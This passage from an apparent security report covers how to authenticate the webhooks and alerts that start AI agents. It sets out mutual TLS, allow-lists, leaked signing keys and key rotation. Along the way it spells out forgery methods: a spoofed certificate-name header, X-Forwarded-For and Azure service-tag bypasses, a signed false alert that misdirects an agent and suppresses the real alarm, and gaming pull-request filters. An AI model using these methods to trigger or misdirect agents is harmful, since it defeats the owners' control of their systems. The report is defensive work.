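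Mutual TLS helps where a signature doesn't, because an attacker with a captured alert or a stolen HMAC secret still needs the monitor's private key to connect. Klarna, a payments company that offers client certificates for its webhooks, claims that they give stronger guarantees than HMAC alone. That is true only for the connection itself, and mutual TLS doesn't authenticate anything behind it. Upvest, which runs investment services for banks and apps, advises customers in *Implementing mTLS* to use both mutual TLS and signatures.

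Many companies put a load balancer in front of their servers to distribute requests, and the TLS connection usually ends there. The program behind it receives a plain request without the client's certificate. Slack, which offers client certificates for the requests it sends to other companies' apps, describes the usual workaround. The load balancer checks the certificate and copies the name from it into a header, and the program compares that name with the one it expects.

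Now suppose an attacker has broken into the server that runs the shop's public website. That server shares an internal network with the program that starts the agent, so the attacker can go around the load balancer and send this request directly:

```
POST /alerts HTTP/1.1
Host: agent-ingest.shop.example
X-Client-Certificate-SAN: payments-monitor.shop.example

{"incidentId":"pay-418","title":"Card payments failing","affectedResources":["search-index"]}
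```

The attacker has no certificate or private key and just typed the monitor's name into the header. The program can't distinguish this request from one that came through the load balancer, so it sends the agent to the search index.

The same forgery can work from outside. If the load balancer adds its header without removing an existing one, the program receives both and may read the attacker's. Slack tells developers to check that the header isn't already in the request. The load balancer should delete any incoming copy, including from requests that arrive without a certificate.

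To close the internal route, the program should accept connections only from the load balancer, ideally using mutual TLS for those connections too. Checking a signature inside the program also stops both forgeries, since the attacker can't sign the false alert.

### One certificate for every customer

A valid certificate can identify the service that sent a webhook without identifying the customer who set it up. TradingView's *Webhook authentication* lists the fields in the certificate that this market-charting service presents with its webhooks. They identify TradingView, Inc., but not the customer who set up the alert. If a trading firm's agent starts on any request with that certificate, a stranger could presumably start it by opening an account and creating an alert with the firm's webhook address. TradingView would deliver the alert with a genuine certificate. Amazon SNS has the same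 weakness, because it signs whatever any customer publishes.

Slack's client certificate identifies only Slack, but Slack gives each app its own signing secret. A receiver that checks both can confirm that Slack opened the connection and that the message is for its own app. If a provider doesn't give each customer its own secret, the receiver can check for an account number in the payload, but this works only if the provider, rather than the customer, writes that number.

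*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) is a draft protocol for agents that report their own condition to a server. The server must reject a report if the agent named in it doesn't match the credential that came with it, unless that credential has explicit permission to report on other agents. A company with its own monitors could apply the same rule and refuse an alert labelled "payments" that arrives with the search monitor's certificate.

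### Who offers client certificates

Services that send webhooks support mutual TLS more often than those that receive alerts. Slack, Klarna, Upvest and TradingView all send webhooks with client certificates. *mTLS support for custom webhooks* (Gevorgyan, 2026) announced in July that customers of Adobe's automation tool Fusion can add their own certificate and private key. AppDynamics, a monitoring product, can present a client certificate when it sends alerts to services such as PagerDuty and ServiceNow, according to Splunk's *Mutual TLS Authentication*.

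A certificate only helps if the other side checks it. PagerDuty, which passes alerts to on-call engineers, supported mutual TLS only for the webhooks it sends, so it could not check the certificate of whoever sent it an event. O'Donnell, a member of its support staff, told a customer this in *I want to use MTLS while sending an event to Pagerduty*. The reply has no date, so this may have changed.

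Agent platforms seem to be in a similar position. In its security guide for DevOps Agent, AWS doesn't mention client certificates for webhook triggers, and Anthropic's routines use bearer tokens. A company that wants mutual TLS in front of such an agent has to run its own gateway, which checks the monitor's certificate and then signs the alert for AWS. The gateway can't stop someone who has stolen the HMAC secret, because they can send alerts straight to AWS's address.

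### Public authorities are withdrawing them

Until recently, a sender could often use an ordinary website certificate as its client certificate, because many public authorities marked their certificates for both uses. Browser makers are ending this. Chrome trusts only authorities that follow Google's rules, and Google wants their hierarchies to serve only websites. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires intermediate certificates, which authorities use to sign their customers' certificates, to be for servers only if they are issued on or after 15 June 2026. From 15 March 2027, the same rule will apply to every new certificate that an authority issues to a customer under a root that Chrome trusts. Older guides may give 15 June 2026 for customer certificates too, because that was Chrome's earlier deadline, as Let's Encrypt's *Chrome Root Program v1.6 and Client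 Certificates* shows.

Certificate authorities are ending the issuance of client certificates before Chrome's deadline. Let's Encrypt's *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025), updated in March 2026, gives 8 July 2026 as the last day the free authority will issue them. Sectigo will stop by 10 February 2027 and DigiCert on 1 March 2027. Sectigo's existing certificates remain valid until they expire or Sectigo revokes them, so some senders won't notice the change until their next renewal.

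Webhook senders have responded in different ways. *Webhooks mTLS documentation* (danielfsousa, 2026) is a proposed change that would remove mutual TLS from the webhook guide of SparkPost, an email delivery service, citing the authorities' decision. Adobe is keeping client certificates but moving them to a new hierarchy between mid-2026 and spring 2027, according to its *mTLS trust chain migration*. Receivers have to add the new root and intermediate certificates to their trust lists, which they can do now without disturbing current connections. A receiver that requires a certificate and misses the update will reject genuine webhooks from Adobe. In its *Support Advisory*, Splunk tells AppDynamics customers who use mutual TLS for alerts to supply a certificate that still permits client use and that the receiver accepts. Slack tells receivers in its guide to trust DigiCert's roots, so they may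 need to update their trust lists too.

Chrome's policy doesn't cover private authorities, which a company runs for its own machines, and Let's Encrypt says they suit many uses of client certificates better. This seems right for triggers. A receiver that trusts a public authority depends entirely on the name check, because anyone can get a certificate from the same authority. If the shop trusts only its own authority, a stranger's certificate already fails the chain check. Outside senders can also run private authorities. Plain, a customer-support platform, signs its client certificate with its own and gives receivers the file they need to check it.

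A receiver could also keep genuine webhooks working by ignoring the permitted-use field and accepting website certificates from senders. This is a poor solution, because anyone who stole a key from a sender's web server could then authenticate as the sender.

### When certificates are worth the trouble

RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, part of a guide to securing AI systems, recommends mutual TLS in one line and doesn't discuss the work it takes. The obvious objection is that certificates add too little to justify that work. An HMAC secret is a line in a settings file that works until somebody changes it, while a certificate expires and has to be replaced. Adobe says that when a customer's certificate for Acrobat Sign webhooks expires, deliveries fail until the customer uploads a new one. If the same happened to a payments alarm, card payments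 could fail all night without the agent starting. The flaws in OpenClaw and n8n came from missing checks, not broken HMAC, so a team with limited time should first make sure that its signature checks work.

Those flaws are also the best argument for mutual TLS. A load balancer that required a client certificate would have rejected forged requests before they reached the code that failed to check them. The two checks run in different places, and different people often maintain them, so one mistake is less likely to disable both.

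Automation makes certificates much less work to manage. The shop already has to renew the ingestion point's own certificate, and Let's Encrypt (2026) is shortening its certificate lifetimes to 45 days over two years, which means at least eight renewals a year. These renewals should be automated. If the same system can also renew certificates from a private authority, adding three monitors takes little extra work.

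Mutual TLS is most worthwhile where a company controls both ends of the connection and the agent can do damage, for example by running shell commands or changing code. It is less worthwhile for alerts from an outside provider that uses the same certificate for every customer, or for a read-only agent at a company that would have to build a certificate system from scratch. A company that can implement only one of the two should choose signatures, because they can still be checked after a message passes through queues and load balancers, and they can distinguish one customer from another.

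A private network link is an alternative to mutual TLS when the sender and the agent are in the same cloud. AWS lets customers send webhook traffic from their own virtual network to DevOps Agent through a private endpoint, which keeps the traffic on AWS's networks. This protects the shop's alerts from outside eavesdroppers, and the shop has no client certificates to renew. The link doesn't help with Slack or any other sender outside the cloud. The shop would also still have to sign its alerts, because an attacker who has taken over any machine that can reach the link can use it as easily as the payments monitor can.

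## What do source allow-lists stop?

If an outside sender doesn't offer client certificates, the receiver can still check where a request comes from. A source allow-list contains the sources whose triggers the ingestion point accepts. A network list contains internet addresses. For example, if the shop's agent reacts to GitHub events, the shop can refuse requests from addresses that GitHub doesn't use for webhooks. An identity list contains people or roles, and the ingestion point accepts a trigger only if one of them caused it.

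### Why a network address is hard to fake

Every packet of data on the internet carries a source address, which the sending machine fills in. An attacker can easily write GitHub's address there, but the reply then goes to GitHub instead of the attacker.

HTTP requests usually travel over TCP, a protocol that sets up a connection before either side sends data. Gont and Bellovin (2012), in *Defending against Sequence Number Attacks*, describe the three messages that open it:

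1. The sender chooses a number and sends it.
2. The receiver confirms that number and sends one of its own.
3. The sender confirms the receiver's number.

The second message goes to the address that the sender gave in the first, so an attacker who gave GitHub's address never sees the receiver's number and has to guess it. The number has 32 bits, so a single guess has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right.

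Guessing used to be much easier. Many systems raised the number by a fixed amount every second and again for every new connection, so an attacker could open an ordinary connection, note the number and predict the next one. Morris described this attack in 1985. Gont and Bellovin specify a better way to choose the number:

number = M + F(local address, local port, remote address, remote port, secret key)

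M is a timer that goes up every 4 microseconds, and F is a function that nobody can compute without the secret key. The attacker's own connection has a different remote address from GitHub's, so its sequence number no longer helps the attacker guess the one GitHub's connection will get. Even so, Gont and Bellovin call hard-to-guess sequence numbers "a palliative measure" and recommend cryptographic authentication.

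A patient attacker can try to guess the number by brute force. Openwall (2013) estimated an average of 3 × 2^32 packets per faked connection, which takes about 12 hours at 300,000 packets a second. *TCP Spoofing* (2024), a conference paper, showed that attackers can also send data reliably over such a connection. Rossow and Pan explain one reason in *How Ghost ACKs Enable For Efficient IP-spoofed TCP Connections*. Windows, Linux and BSD accepted confirmations of data they had never sent, so an attacker with a faked connection needed far fewer guesses to add data to it, at most four in the worst configurations. Linux has since fixed this.

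These attacks matter less if the ingestion point accepts only HTTPS, because the attacker would also have to complete the TLS handshake, which is impossible without seeing the receiver's half of the key exchange. To get past a correct IP allow-list, an attacker therefore needs to send from a listed address or intercept the traffic to one.

### Sharing an address with strangers

Sending from a listed address can be easy, because cloud services send many customers' requests from the same addresses. Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, can write firewall rules using service tags, which are ready-made lists of the addresses that belong to each Azure service.

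*These Services Shall Not Pass* (2024), from the security company Tenable, shows that strangers could get past such rules using availability tests, in which Microsoft's machines request a customer's web page to check that it works. The victim in the demonstration ran an internal web application that accepted only requests with the tag for these tests, so it refused a direct request from the attacker. The attacker then created their own availability test and aimed it at the victim's application. This request came from Microsoft's addresses, so the application answered, and the attacker could read the response. The attacker could also choose the HTTP method and add headers.

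Tenable and Microsoft found variants in more than ten Azure services, although what an attacker can do differs by service. One of these services is Azure Action Group, which sends Azure's alerts. If the shop accepted any request with that service's tag without further checks, another Azure customer could presumably start the shop's agent.

Microsoft at first confirmed a vulnerability and paid Tenable a bounty, but later decided that the tags worked as designed and changed its documentation. Microsoft's *Improved Guidance for Azure Network Service Tags* (2024) says that customers should not treat tags as "a security boundary" and that nobody had found any abuse. Tenable still calls it a vulnerability. Both companies recommend authentication, so the disagreement hardly matters to a receiver. For availability tests, Microsoft suggests putting a secret token in a header, which is a bearer token.

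Allow-listing GitHub's addresses has the same weakness. Anyone can create a repository with a webhook that points at the shop's ingestion point, and GitHub will deliver the events from its usual addresses. GitHub's published ranges also include machines that run customers' automated builds, so if the shop allowed every range instead of only the webhook ranges, it would accept requests from a stranger's build script.

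### Reading the address from the wrong place

When a load balancer sits in front of the ingestion point, every connection to the program behind it comes from the load balancer's address. Proxies therefore pass on the original address in the X-Forwarded-For header. Each proxy normally extends the header on the right with the address that contacted it.

Suppose an attacker at 203.0.113.50 sends a request that already contains this header, with one of GitHub's addresses in it. After the load balancer has added the real address, the program receives:

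```
X-Forwarded-For: 192.30.252.10, 203.0.113.50
```

A program that reads the leftmost address in the header will treat the request as GitHub's. chi, a Go library for web programs, did this, so attackers could bypass address lists, according to GitLab's *GHSA-3fxj-6jh8-hvhx* (2026). GCVE's vulnerability database entry *GHSA-2RGF-HM63-5QPH* (2026) describes the same flaw in OpenClaw, which read the leftmost address when a request came through a trusted proxy. With one load balancer, the program should read the last address, because the load balancer added it.

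Corgea's *OpenClaw optional voice-call plugin*, a copy of a related advisory, recommends ignoring these headers unless the owner has explicitly chosen to trust them. Owners who can't upgrade should remove the headers from incoming requests at the edge of the network. The same precaution stops an attacker from supplying a false certificate name in a header.

Ignoring the header is also risky if the program trusts the connection's address instead. OpenClaw's connection to BlueBubbles, which carries iMessages, had the exemption for local requests described earlier, in effect an allow-list with one entry. When OpenClaw ran behind a proxy on the same machine, strangers could send the agent messages even if the owner had set a password, according to GCVE's *GHSA-XC7W-V5X6-CC87* (2026). NVD's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) lists versions before 2026.2.12 as affected.

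After that fix, requests without a password could still get in if the owner hadn't set one. CVELogic's *OpenClaw*, a copy of the follow-up advisory, describes a second fix, planned for version 2026.2.21, that replaces the address rules with a single check of the secret.

### Old lists and careless comparisons

In 2019 GitHub began sending webhooks from a second block of addresses, 140.82.112.0/20, as well as 192.30.252.0/22. The number after the slash is how many of an address's 32 bits are fixed, so the old block contains 2^10, or 1,024, addresses and the new one contains 2^12, or 4,096. GitHub announced the change eleven days ahead in *Webhook IP addresses are changing* (2019), although the new block had been in its machine-readable list since May 2018.

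A receiver that missed the notice would have rejected genuine events from the new block. This is hard to notice while other events still arrive from the old block. An outdated list can also admit the wrong people, because somebody else may get an address that the provider has given up. GitHub still changes its addresses from time to time and doesn't recommend allow-lists based on them. A receiver that uses one anyway should automatically fetch the current ranges at regular intervals.

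An allow-list can also fail because the program compares addresses incorrectly. n8n lets users restrict a webhook to certain addresses, but affected versions only checked whether the caller's address contained a listed one as text. OSV's *GHSA-w96v-gf22-crwp* (2026) lists versions from 1.36.0 up to the fix in 2.2.0 as affected. If a user listed 192.0.2.1, n8n also accepted 110 other addresses, 192.0.2.10 to 192.0.2.19 and 192.0.2.100 to 192.0.2.199. An attacker would need one of these, which is most realistic if the legitimate sender is in a public cloud where other customers have nearby addresses.

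Short entries were worse because they matched more unintended addresses. A user who entered "10." to allow an internal network would also have let in 110.1.2.3 and 203.10.5.6. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 5.3 out of 10. It recommends that users who can't upgrade avoid short entries, filter addresses in a firewall or proxy, and add a secret or signature.

### Lists of people

A network allow-list can show that an event came from GitHub, but not which GitHub user caused it. An identity allow-list checks the payload fields that name the user. The receiver has to verify the signature first, or a forger could write in an approved name.

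GitHub's pull-request events include the author's username, a numeric account ID and the author's relation to the repository, such as owner, member or contributor. A receiver can require a particular account or role. "Contributor" is a weak requirement because it includes anyone who has had a change accepted, even a typo fix.

In Claude Code, Anthropic lets the owner of a scheduled task filter the pull requests that start it. A filter can require, for example, that a field equals or contains certain text, and a pull request has to pass all the filters. Anthropic offers them as a way to narrow down which pull requests start a session. Whether they also keep an attacker out depends on who controls the field:

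| Filter | Who controls the field | What an attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Title contains "hotfix" | The author | Type the word |
| Name of the branch with the changes contains "auth-provider" | The author | Name the branch accordingly |
| Not a draft | The author | Mark the pull request as ready |
| Label "needs-backport" | A maintainer | Persuade a maintainer or take over their account |

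The title filter picks out urgent repairs if everyone is honest, but anyone who can open a pull request can write "hotfix" in its title. GitHub doesn't let outsiders label pull requests in somebody else's repository, so a maintainer has to decide to add the label.

However, the label stays in place when the author adds new commits. If the task runs on every update, an attacker can propose a harmless change, wait for the label and then trigger another run by pushing a different change. It is safer to start the task only when a maintainer adds the label, and to remove the label when new commits arrive.

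Labels are also less useful if software adds them. In one of Anthropic's example tasks, Claude reads new issues every weeknight and labels them. If a similar task labelled pull requests based on their text, an attacker could get the label by writing suitable text, and filtering on the label would be no better than filtering on the title.

### Names that users can change

An identity list can also fail because it relies on names that users can change. Suwansathit and colleagues analyze 35 OpenClaw advisories about incoming messages, and in 13 of them the allow-list accepted display names or usernames.

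Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, gives each account a permanent ID and a display name that the user can change. If an owner put "alice" on the allow-list, OpenClaw accepted the account with that ID, but also anyone who had changed their display name to "alice".

Only one person can hold a Telegram username at a time, but if Alice gives hers up, the next person to register it gets her access to the agent. OpenClaw's developers had written an automated test to confirm that usernames on the allow-list worked. The fix reversed this test, which now passes only if OpenClaw blocks a message from a listed username.

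OpenClaw also gained a tool that looks up each listed Telegram username and replaces it with the account's numeric ID. Without this tool, the repair would have locked out people whom owners had listed by username. But the tool presumably finds whoever holds the username at that moment. If someone else has already taken over @alice, the tool would make the wrong person's access permanent, so owners should check the result.

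The paper suggests asking whether an identity field is fixed and assigned by the platform or can be changed by the user. GitHub's numeric account IDs pass this test, but usernames fail because a user can change theirs and somebody else can then claim the old one. As with the missing signature checks, Suwansathit and colleagues recommend shared code, and they argue that one function for choosing the right field would have prevented all thirteen flaws. This is plausible, since every affected platform documents the difference between fixed and changeable fields. A permanent ID identifies only an account, so checking it doesn't stop someone who has taken over Alice's.

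### What a list adds to a valid signature

As long as the signing key stays secret, a source allow-list adds little protection against forgery. Like mutual TLS, it blocks most outsiders before they can exploit a faulty signature check, but it doesn't block attackers who can send requests through the allowed service.

A source allow-list is more useful once the signing key has leaked. Suppose an attacker finds the payments monitor's HMAC secret in an old backup. They can sign any alert, but if the ingestion point accepts alerts only from the monitor's address, they also have to send from there. That may be easier than it sounds, because machines on a private network often share one outgoing address. If the shop's public website uses the same address as the monitor, an attacker who has broken into the website can send false alerts from that address. Giving the monitors their own outgoing address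 prevents this.

How much protection an allow-list gives with an outside provider depends on how much of the message a customer can write. GitHub's *Best practices for using webhooks* advises users to set a random secret for each webhook. A thief who has the shop's secret can enter it in a webhook on their own repository and point that webhook at the shop. GitHub will then sign the thief's events with that secret and send them from its own addresses.

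But the thief can't change the repository ID that GitHub writes into each event, so the shop can reject events from any repository but its own. The shop still needs the network list, because without it the thief could write a false event with the shop's repository ID, sign it and send it from anywhere. If a provider lets customers write the whole request body, the two checks fail even together, because the thief can have the provider deliver an entirely forged event.

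An identity list can't stop someone with a stolen key, because they can put any author or label in the event. The receiver can instead query GitHub to check whether the pull request exists and has the label.

In its security guide, AWS mentions signatures and private endpoints for webhooks to its DevOps Agent, but not source allow-lists. The guide lists six addresses for each of six regions, but the agent uses these for its own calls to customers' tools, so they don't belong on a list of alert senders. A company that wants an allow-list in front of the agent needs its own gateway, as it does for client certificates, and a thief with the AWS secret can bypass that gateway.

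A receiver that checks addresses in its own code rather than in a firewall can also check the signatures of requests from unlisted addresses before rejecting them. A valid signature on such a request means the list is out of date or somebody else has the key.

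## What happens when a signing key leaks?

Signatures, bearer tokens and client certificates all depend on the sender keeping something secret. If an attacker copies the payments monitor's signing key, the ingestion point can't distinguish the attacker's alerts from the monitor's. The shop then has to revoke the stolen key, give the monitor a new one, and find out what its agent has done since the leak.

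### How keys get out

Many keys leak because a programmer writes them into a script to get it working and later publishes the script. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian sells tools that find leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming figures, but its method is fairly careful. It reprocessed its data back to 2021 with the same software to make the years comparable. For the patterns that most often cause false alarms, it counts only secrets that were valid when they first appeared.

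Keeping the code private doesn't solve the problem. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones, although the internal repositories presumably belong to its customers, who may not be typical. In 28% of the incidents it recorded in 2025, the secret appeared only outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. People often paste keys there while fixing something urgent, such as an alert that has stopped arriving.

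Build systems, which turn source code into a finished program, can copy secrets into files that people may not think to check. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) describes a scan of open-source Android projects in which cloud service keys were disproportionately in automatically generated files. It suggests that accidentally packaged logs may explain some of the worst cases.

Attackers also target build servers. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack of late 2025, they planted code in npm packages, which are ready-made JavaScript components, and the code searched each machine for secrets during installation. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 of these machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Build servers made up 59% of the machines.

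A supplier can also leak a customer's key. In October 2025, according to GitGuardian, attackers copied 570 GB of data from a server that Red Hat's consultants used. The data included customer reports containing keys and access tokens, and the breach affected about 800 organisations. A consultant who sets up a company's alerts could easily record the signing key in a similar report.

The alerting tool needs the key for every alert, so its settings are another place the key can leak. AWS and Anthropic show a new credential only once, but the customer then has to paste it into the tool. If the tool's settings page displays the credential in full, anyone with access to that page can copy it.

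### GitHub's leaked webhook secrets

Sometimes the sender leaks the key. GitHub signs its webhooks with HMAC, so the secret should never travel with the message. *HCSEC-2026-09* (2026), a HashiCorp security bulletin for users of the infrastructure tool Terraform, relays GitHub's disclosure that a bug in its webhook platform sent the secret with some deliveries. From 11 September to 10 December 2025, and again briefly on 5 January 2026, those deliveries included the secret in a header called X-Github-Encoded-Secret. The secret was encoded in base64, which anyone can reverse. GitHub fixed the bug on 26 January.

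A captured delivery with this header was as useful to an attacker as a bearer token, because it contained everything needed to sign new messages. According to CircleCI's *GitHub Webhook Secret Exposure* (2026), HTTPS still hid the header from eavesdroppers, and GitHub had no evidence that anyone had intercepted a secret. The greater danger was that a proxy or logging tool on the receiving side might have stored the header. HashiCorp advised customers who run Terraform on their own servers to search their load balancers, proxies, gateways and logging systems for it.

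GitHub began emailing the owners of affected webhooks on 14 April, eleven weeks after the fix, and advised them to replace their secrets. HashiCorp replaced the secrets automatically for customers of its hosted service. CircleCI, which builds and tests code when a repository changes, warned that following GitHub's instructions would stop its users' pipelines. Its users instead had to write down their trigger's settings, delete the trigger, create it again and push a change to test it.

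Joshua, in *GitHub webhook secret rotation*, advised users of Gearset, a deployment tool, to keep the old secret, arguing that only Gearset could see the header and it already had the secret. That is reasonable as long as none of Gearset's systems recorded the header where others could read it, but a customer can't check this. Gearset also didn't support changing the secret. If a user deleted the webhook and had Gearset recreate it, the new one got the same secret.

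### How long a leaked key keeps working

Each year GitGuardian retests the secrets it confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. The 64% figure covers only those confirmed secrets, although a heading in GitGuardian's report applies it to all secrets leaked in 2022.

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), academic researchers with no product to sell, found a similar problem on websites. For *Keys on Doormats*, they searched the landing pages of about ten million sites, using data from September 2025. Their software flagged about two million possible keys for 14 services, but harmless test requests to each service confirmed only 1,748, or 0.09%, so raw counts of leaked secrets can be very misleading. They then looked for the confirmed keys in older copies of the same pages, going back five years. On average, a key had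 been public for 12 months. This average leaves out keys that their owners had already revoked, so it probably overstates how long a typical leaked key lasts.

The researchers also emailed the owners and checked the keys every day for two weeks. The number of exposures on the websites fell by 50%, from 1,405 to 706, but the number of working keys fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners apparently thought deleting a key from the page was enough, although anyone who had copied it could still use it. After almost six months, 660 keys still worked.

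Neither source gives separate figures for webhook signing secrets, which are harder to test than API keys. A scanner can check an API key by calling the service that issued it, but only the receiver can check a webhook secret. GitGuardian (2026) estimates that vendors offer no way to test about 46% of critical secrets.

A thief could presumably test a stolen webhook secret without leaving a suspicious run behind. According to AWS, a message with a malformed payload can get an HTTP 200 response without starting an investigation.

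There is little reason to think owners replace webhook secrets sooner than other keys. Turbot's *Configuring Event Handler Key Rotation*, a guide to a cloud-management product, lists "Never" as the default interval for replacing webhook secrets.

### What a thief can do

Suppose the payments monitor's last alert was "pay-417", and a thief has its HMAC secret. The thief writes a new alert, puts the current time in front of it and signs this string:

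```
2026-10-07T04:40:00.000Z:{"incidentId":"pay-418","title":"Product search returns empty pages","affectedResources":["search-index"]}
```

The ingestion point carries out all its checks correctly, and the alert passes every one:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the signature come from someone with the monitor's secret? | Yes, because the thief has it |
| Is the text unchanged since the sender signed it? | Yes, because the thief signed this exact text |
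| Is the timestamp recent? | Yes, because the thief wrote it a moment ago |
| Is the identifier new? | Yes, because the monitor hasn't used "pay-418" yet |

The false alert also uses up the identifier. If the monitor numbers its alerts in order, its next genuine alert will have the same number, and the ingestion point will discard it as a duplicate. With one message, the thief has both sent the agent to the search index and suppressed the next payments alarm.

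*GitHub Webhook Secret*, a reference entry from the identity-management company SailPoint, notes that a signing secret doesn't give access to repositories or account features. A thief also can't use it to read earlier alerts, because HMAC signs messages without encrypting them.

A stolen bearer token gives a thief much the same power as a stolen signing key, and the thief doesn't have to compute a signature. A thief with a Claude Code token can start only one routine, but the thief and the legitimate monitor share that routine's limit of 30 starts an hour. If the thief uses all 30, Anthropic rejects the monitor's alerts until the hour is over.

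Postel's *Key rotation* points out that receivers never hold a private signing key, such as an Ed25519 key. A thief therefore has to get it from the sender. The thief can then sign alerts for every ingestion point that trusts the matching public key, so one stolen signing key can do more damage than one stolen HMAC secret.

A thief with the private key for the payments monitor's client certificate can connect as the monitor, but still needs the signing key if the ingestion point also requires a signature. The thief can't decrypt connections recorded earlier, because TLS 1.3 creates new encryption keys for each connection. *Atlas* (2026), a design for authenticating internet-connected devices, gives each device its own key and certificate, so a thief with one key can impersonate only one device. The shop can do the same with its three monitors.

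The private authority's key needs much better protection, because a thief who has it can issue certificates in any monitor's name. *C8s* (2026), a design for protecting programs on shared servers, describes this risk for its own certificate service. If the authority's key leaked, the shop would have to stop trusting that authority and reissue all its certificates from a new one, because replacing one monitor's certificate wouldn't stop the thief.

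### Cleaning up after a leak

The shop should revoke the stolen key before it investigates how the thief got it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives a sensible order: stop the task, revoke the credential, preserve evidence, trace where the secret went, and only then delete the remaining copies. Making a repository private or deleting the line of code that contains the key doesn't revoke it. Three of the developers interviewed for *Pushed by Accident* (2022) had neither revoked nor changed their leaked secrets.

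The shop has to revoke the leaked key in every system that accepts it. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a paper on credentials in web applications, warns that a build system may have put the same secret into the production, test and pre-production versions. If so, and the shop replaces only the production key, the thief can still start the agent connected to the test system. After revoking the key, the shop should send each ingestion point a harmless message signed with the old key and confirm that all of them reject it.

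Next, the shop should close the route by which the old key leaked and then issue a new one. Otherwise the thief may get the new key the same way. Closing the route takes minutes if the key was in a public script. If the thief controls the payments monitor itself, the shop has to rebuild the monitor before installing a new key, because any key installed on the compromised monitor would leak immediately.

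The shop then has to find the runs that the thief started. The search should begin on the earliest date the key could have leaked, not the date somebody noticed. For a webhook in the GitHub incident, that would be 11 September 2025, seven months before the first emails. The agent's own records can't show which alerts were false, since all of them had valid signatures, but the shop can compare them with the monitor's record of what it sent:

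| Monitor's record | Agent's record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alert sent | Run with the same text | Genuine |
| Nothing sent | Run started | The thief sent the alert |
| Alert sent | Run with the same identifier but different text | The thief used the identifier first |
| Alert sent | No run | The alert got lost, or the agent discarded it or linked it to another investigation |

This works only if the monitor keeps such a record and the thief couldn't change it. It also misses false alerts that never started their own run. AWS's triage can link a new alert to an active investigation, so the shop should also check the steering messages in genuine investigations.

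If the records no longer exist, the shop can't be sure which runs were genuine. One developer in *Pushed by Accident* similarly described never being completely certain that nobody had misused a secret. The shop can start with the runs that changed something, such as code or tickets, and treat the rest as unreliable.

A run started by a false alert can produce an accurate report that still misleads people. Suppose the agent examined the search index at 04:40, found nothing wrong and told the on-call engineer. The engineer may conclude that the night was quiet, when in fact the thief was copying card numbers. The shop should mark such reports as the result of a false alert, reopen any decision that relied on them, and rerun genuine investigations that received a false steering message.

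Code changes need more care, because a colleague may already have merged them. For Claude Code, the shop can open each past run from the task's history and read what Claude did. It shouldn't rely on the label "Succeeded", which Anthropic says means only that the session ended without a reported failure. The shop should review any pull request from a false run as if a stranger had written it. It also needs to check whether later runs used output from the false run, such as a ticket it created.

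Deleting old copies of the key comes last. Logs that contain the key can also show who might have seen it, so it is better to first save what the investigation needs in a place with restricted access, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends. HashiCorp instead told affected customers to immediately purge logs containing GitHub's header. The handbook also recommends fixing whatever allowed the leak and adding a test for it.

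### Three ways to replace a key

Replacing a key can interrupt genuine alerts. GitGuardian argues that many teams do nothing about a leaked secret because they can't replace it without breaking the systems that use it. How much breaks depends on how the service handles the change.

AWS DevOps Agent requires the customer to remove the old credentials before generating new ones. Removing them disables the stolen key at once, but the webhook then rejects even genuine alerts until the customer creates a new secret and installs it in the monitor. The customer can leave the webhook closed until the monitor is safe.

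In Claude Code, clicking "Regenerate" disables the old token and creates a new one. Genuine alerts then fail until somebody copies the new token into the monitor. The interruption is nearly the same as with AWS, but the owner can't forget to create the replacement. To keep the endpoint closed for longer, the owner can delete the token instead.

Overlapping the old and new secrets avoids the interruption. The messaging service Sent signs each message with both secrets for 24 hours after a change and puts both signatures in the header, according to its guide *Verifying Webhook Signatures*. A receiver can check the signature that matches whichever secret it has.

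After a leak, the overlap is safe only if the receiver handles it correctly. Sent suggests that receivers keep a list of secrets and accept a message if any of them matches. While the old secret is on that list, a thief can use it to sign false alerts, and a receiver that never deletes it would accept them indefinitely. Sent's guide calls a leftover secret harmless under its older, one-step system because it will never match again, but that is true only of Sent's own messages.

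| Design | When the stolen key stops working | What happens to genuine alerts |
|---|---|---|
| AWS: remove, then reissue | On removal | They fail until the monitor has the new secret |
| Claude Code: replace in one step | When the owner generates a new token | They fail until the monitor has the new token |
| Sent: overlap of 24 hours | When the receiver deletes the old secret | They continue if the receiver switches within 24 hours |

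Suppose the shop's monitor sends six alerts a day, and installing a new key takes ten minutes. On average, about 0.04 alerts (6 × 10/1,440) would arrive during the gap, so the shop would lose one alert in every 24 such changes. A thief who could send 30 alerts an hour during a 24-hour overlap would get 720 into the system. Real alerts come in clusters, and an attacker might time an intrusion for the gap, but after a known leak a short interruption is clearly the smaller risk. *Secret rotation*, from the webhook infrastructure company Svix, accepts an overlap for routine changes but recommends immediate replacement after a known exposure.

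If the sender signs each message with both the old key and the new one, the receiver can often replace the old key in a single step instead of keeping both. Genuine messages still pass because they already have a signature that matches the new key, and the stolen key stops working as soon as the receiver switches. If there are several ingestion points, the thief can use the old key at each one until it switches too.

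Customers of AWS and Anthropic can't do this, because the service creates the new credential and cancels the old one before the monitor can receive the new one. They can instead send alerts through their own gateway, which queues them while the key changes and then delivers them with the new credential and, for AWS, a fresh timestamp. The alerts arrive a few minutes late, so the shop should have the monitor page an engineer directly until the new key works.

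## Can anomaly detection catch a forged trigger with a valid signature?

Someone who steals the payments monitor's signing key can write alerts that pass every check at the ingestion point. These forgeries may still differ from real alerts, for example by coming from a new address or naming a service that never appears in the monitor's alerts. Anomaly detection records how each sender normally behaves and warns when a message doesn't fit.

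### What a detector can measure

Suppose the payments monitor sends six alerts a day on average, always from the same address, and has only ever named "payments-db" and "card-gateway" as failing components. A detector at the ingestion point could measure the following:

| Measurement | What would look unusual | How a thief with the key avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Twenty alerts in an hour | Send one |
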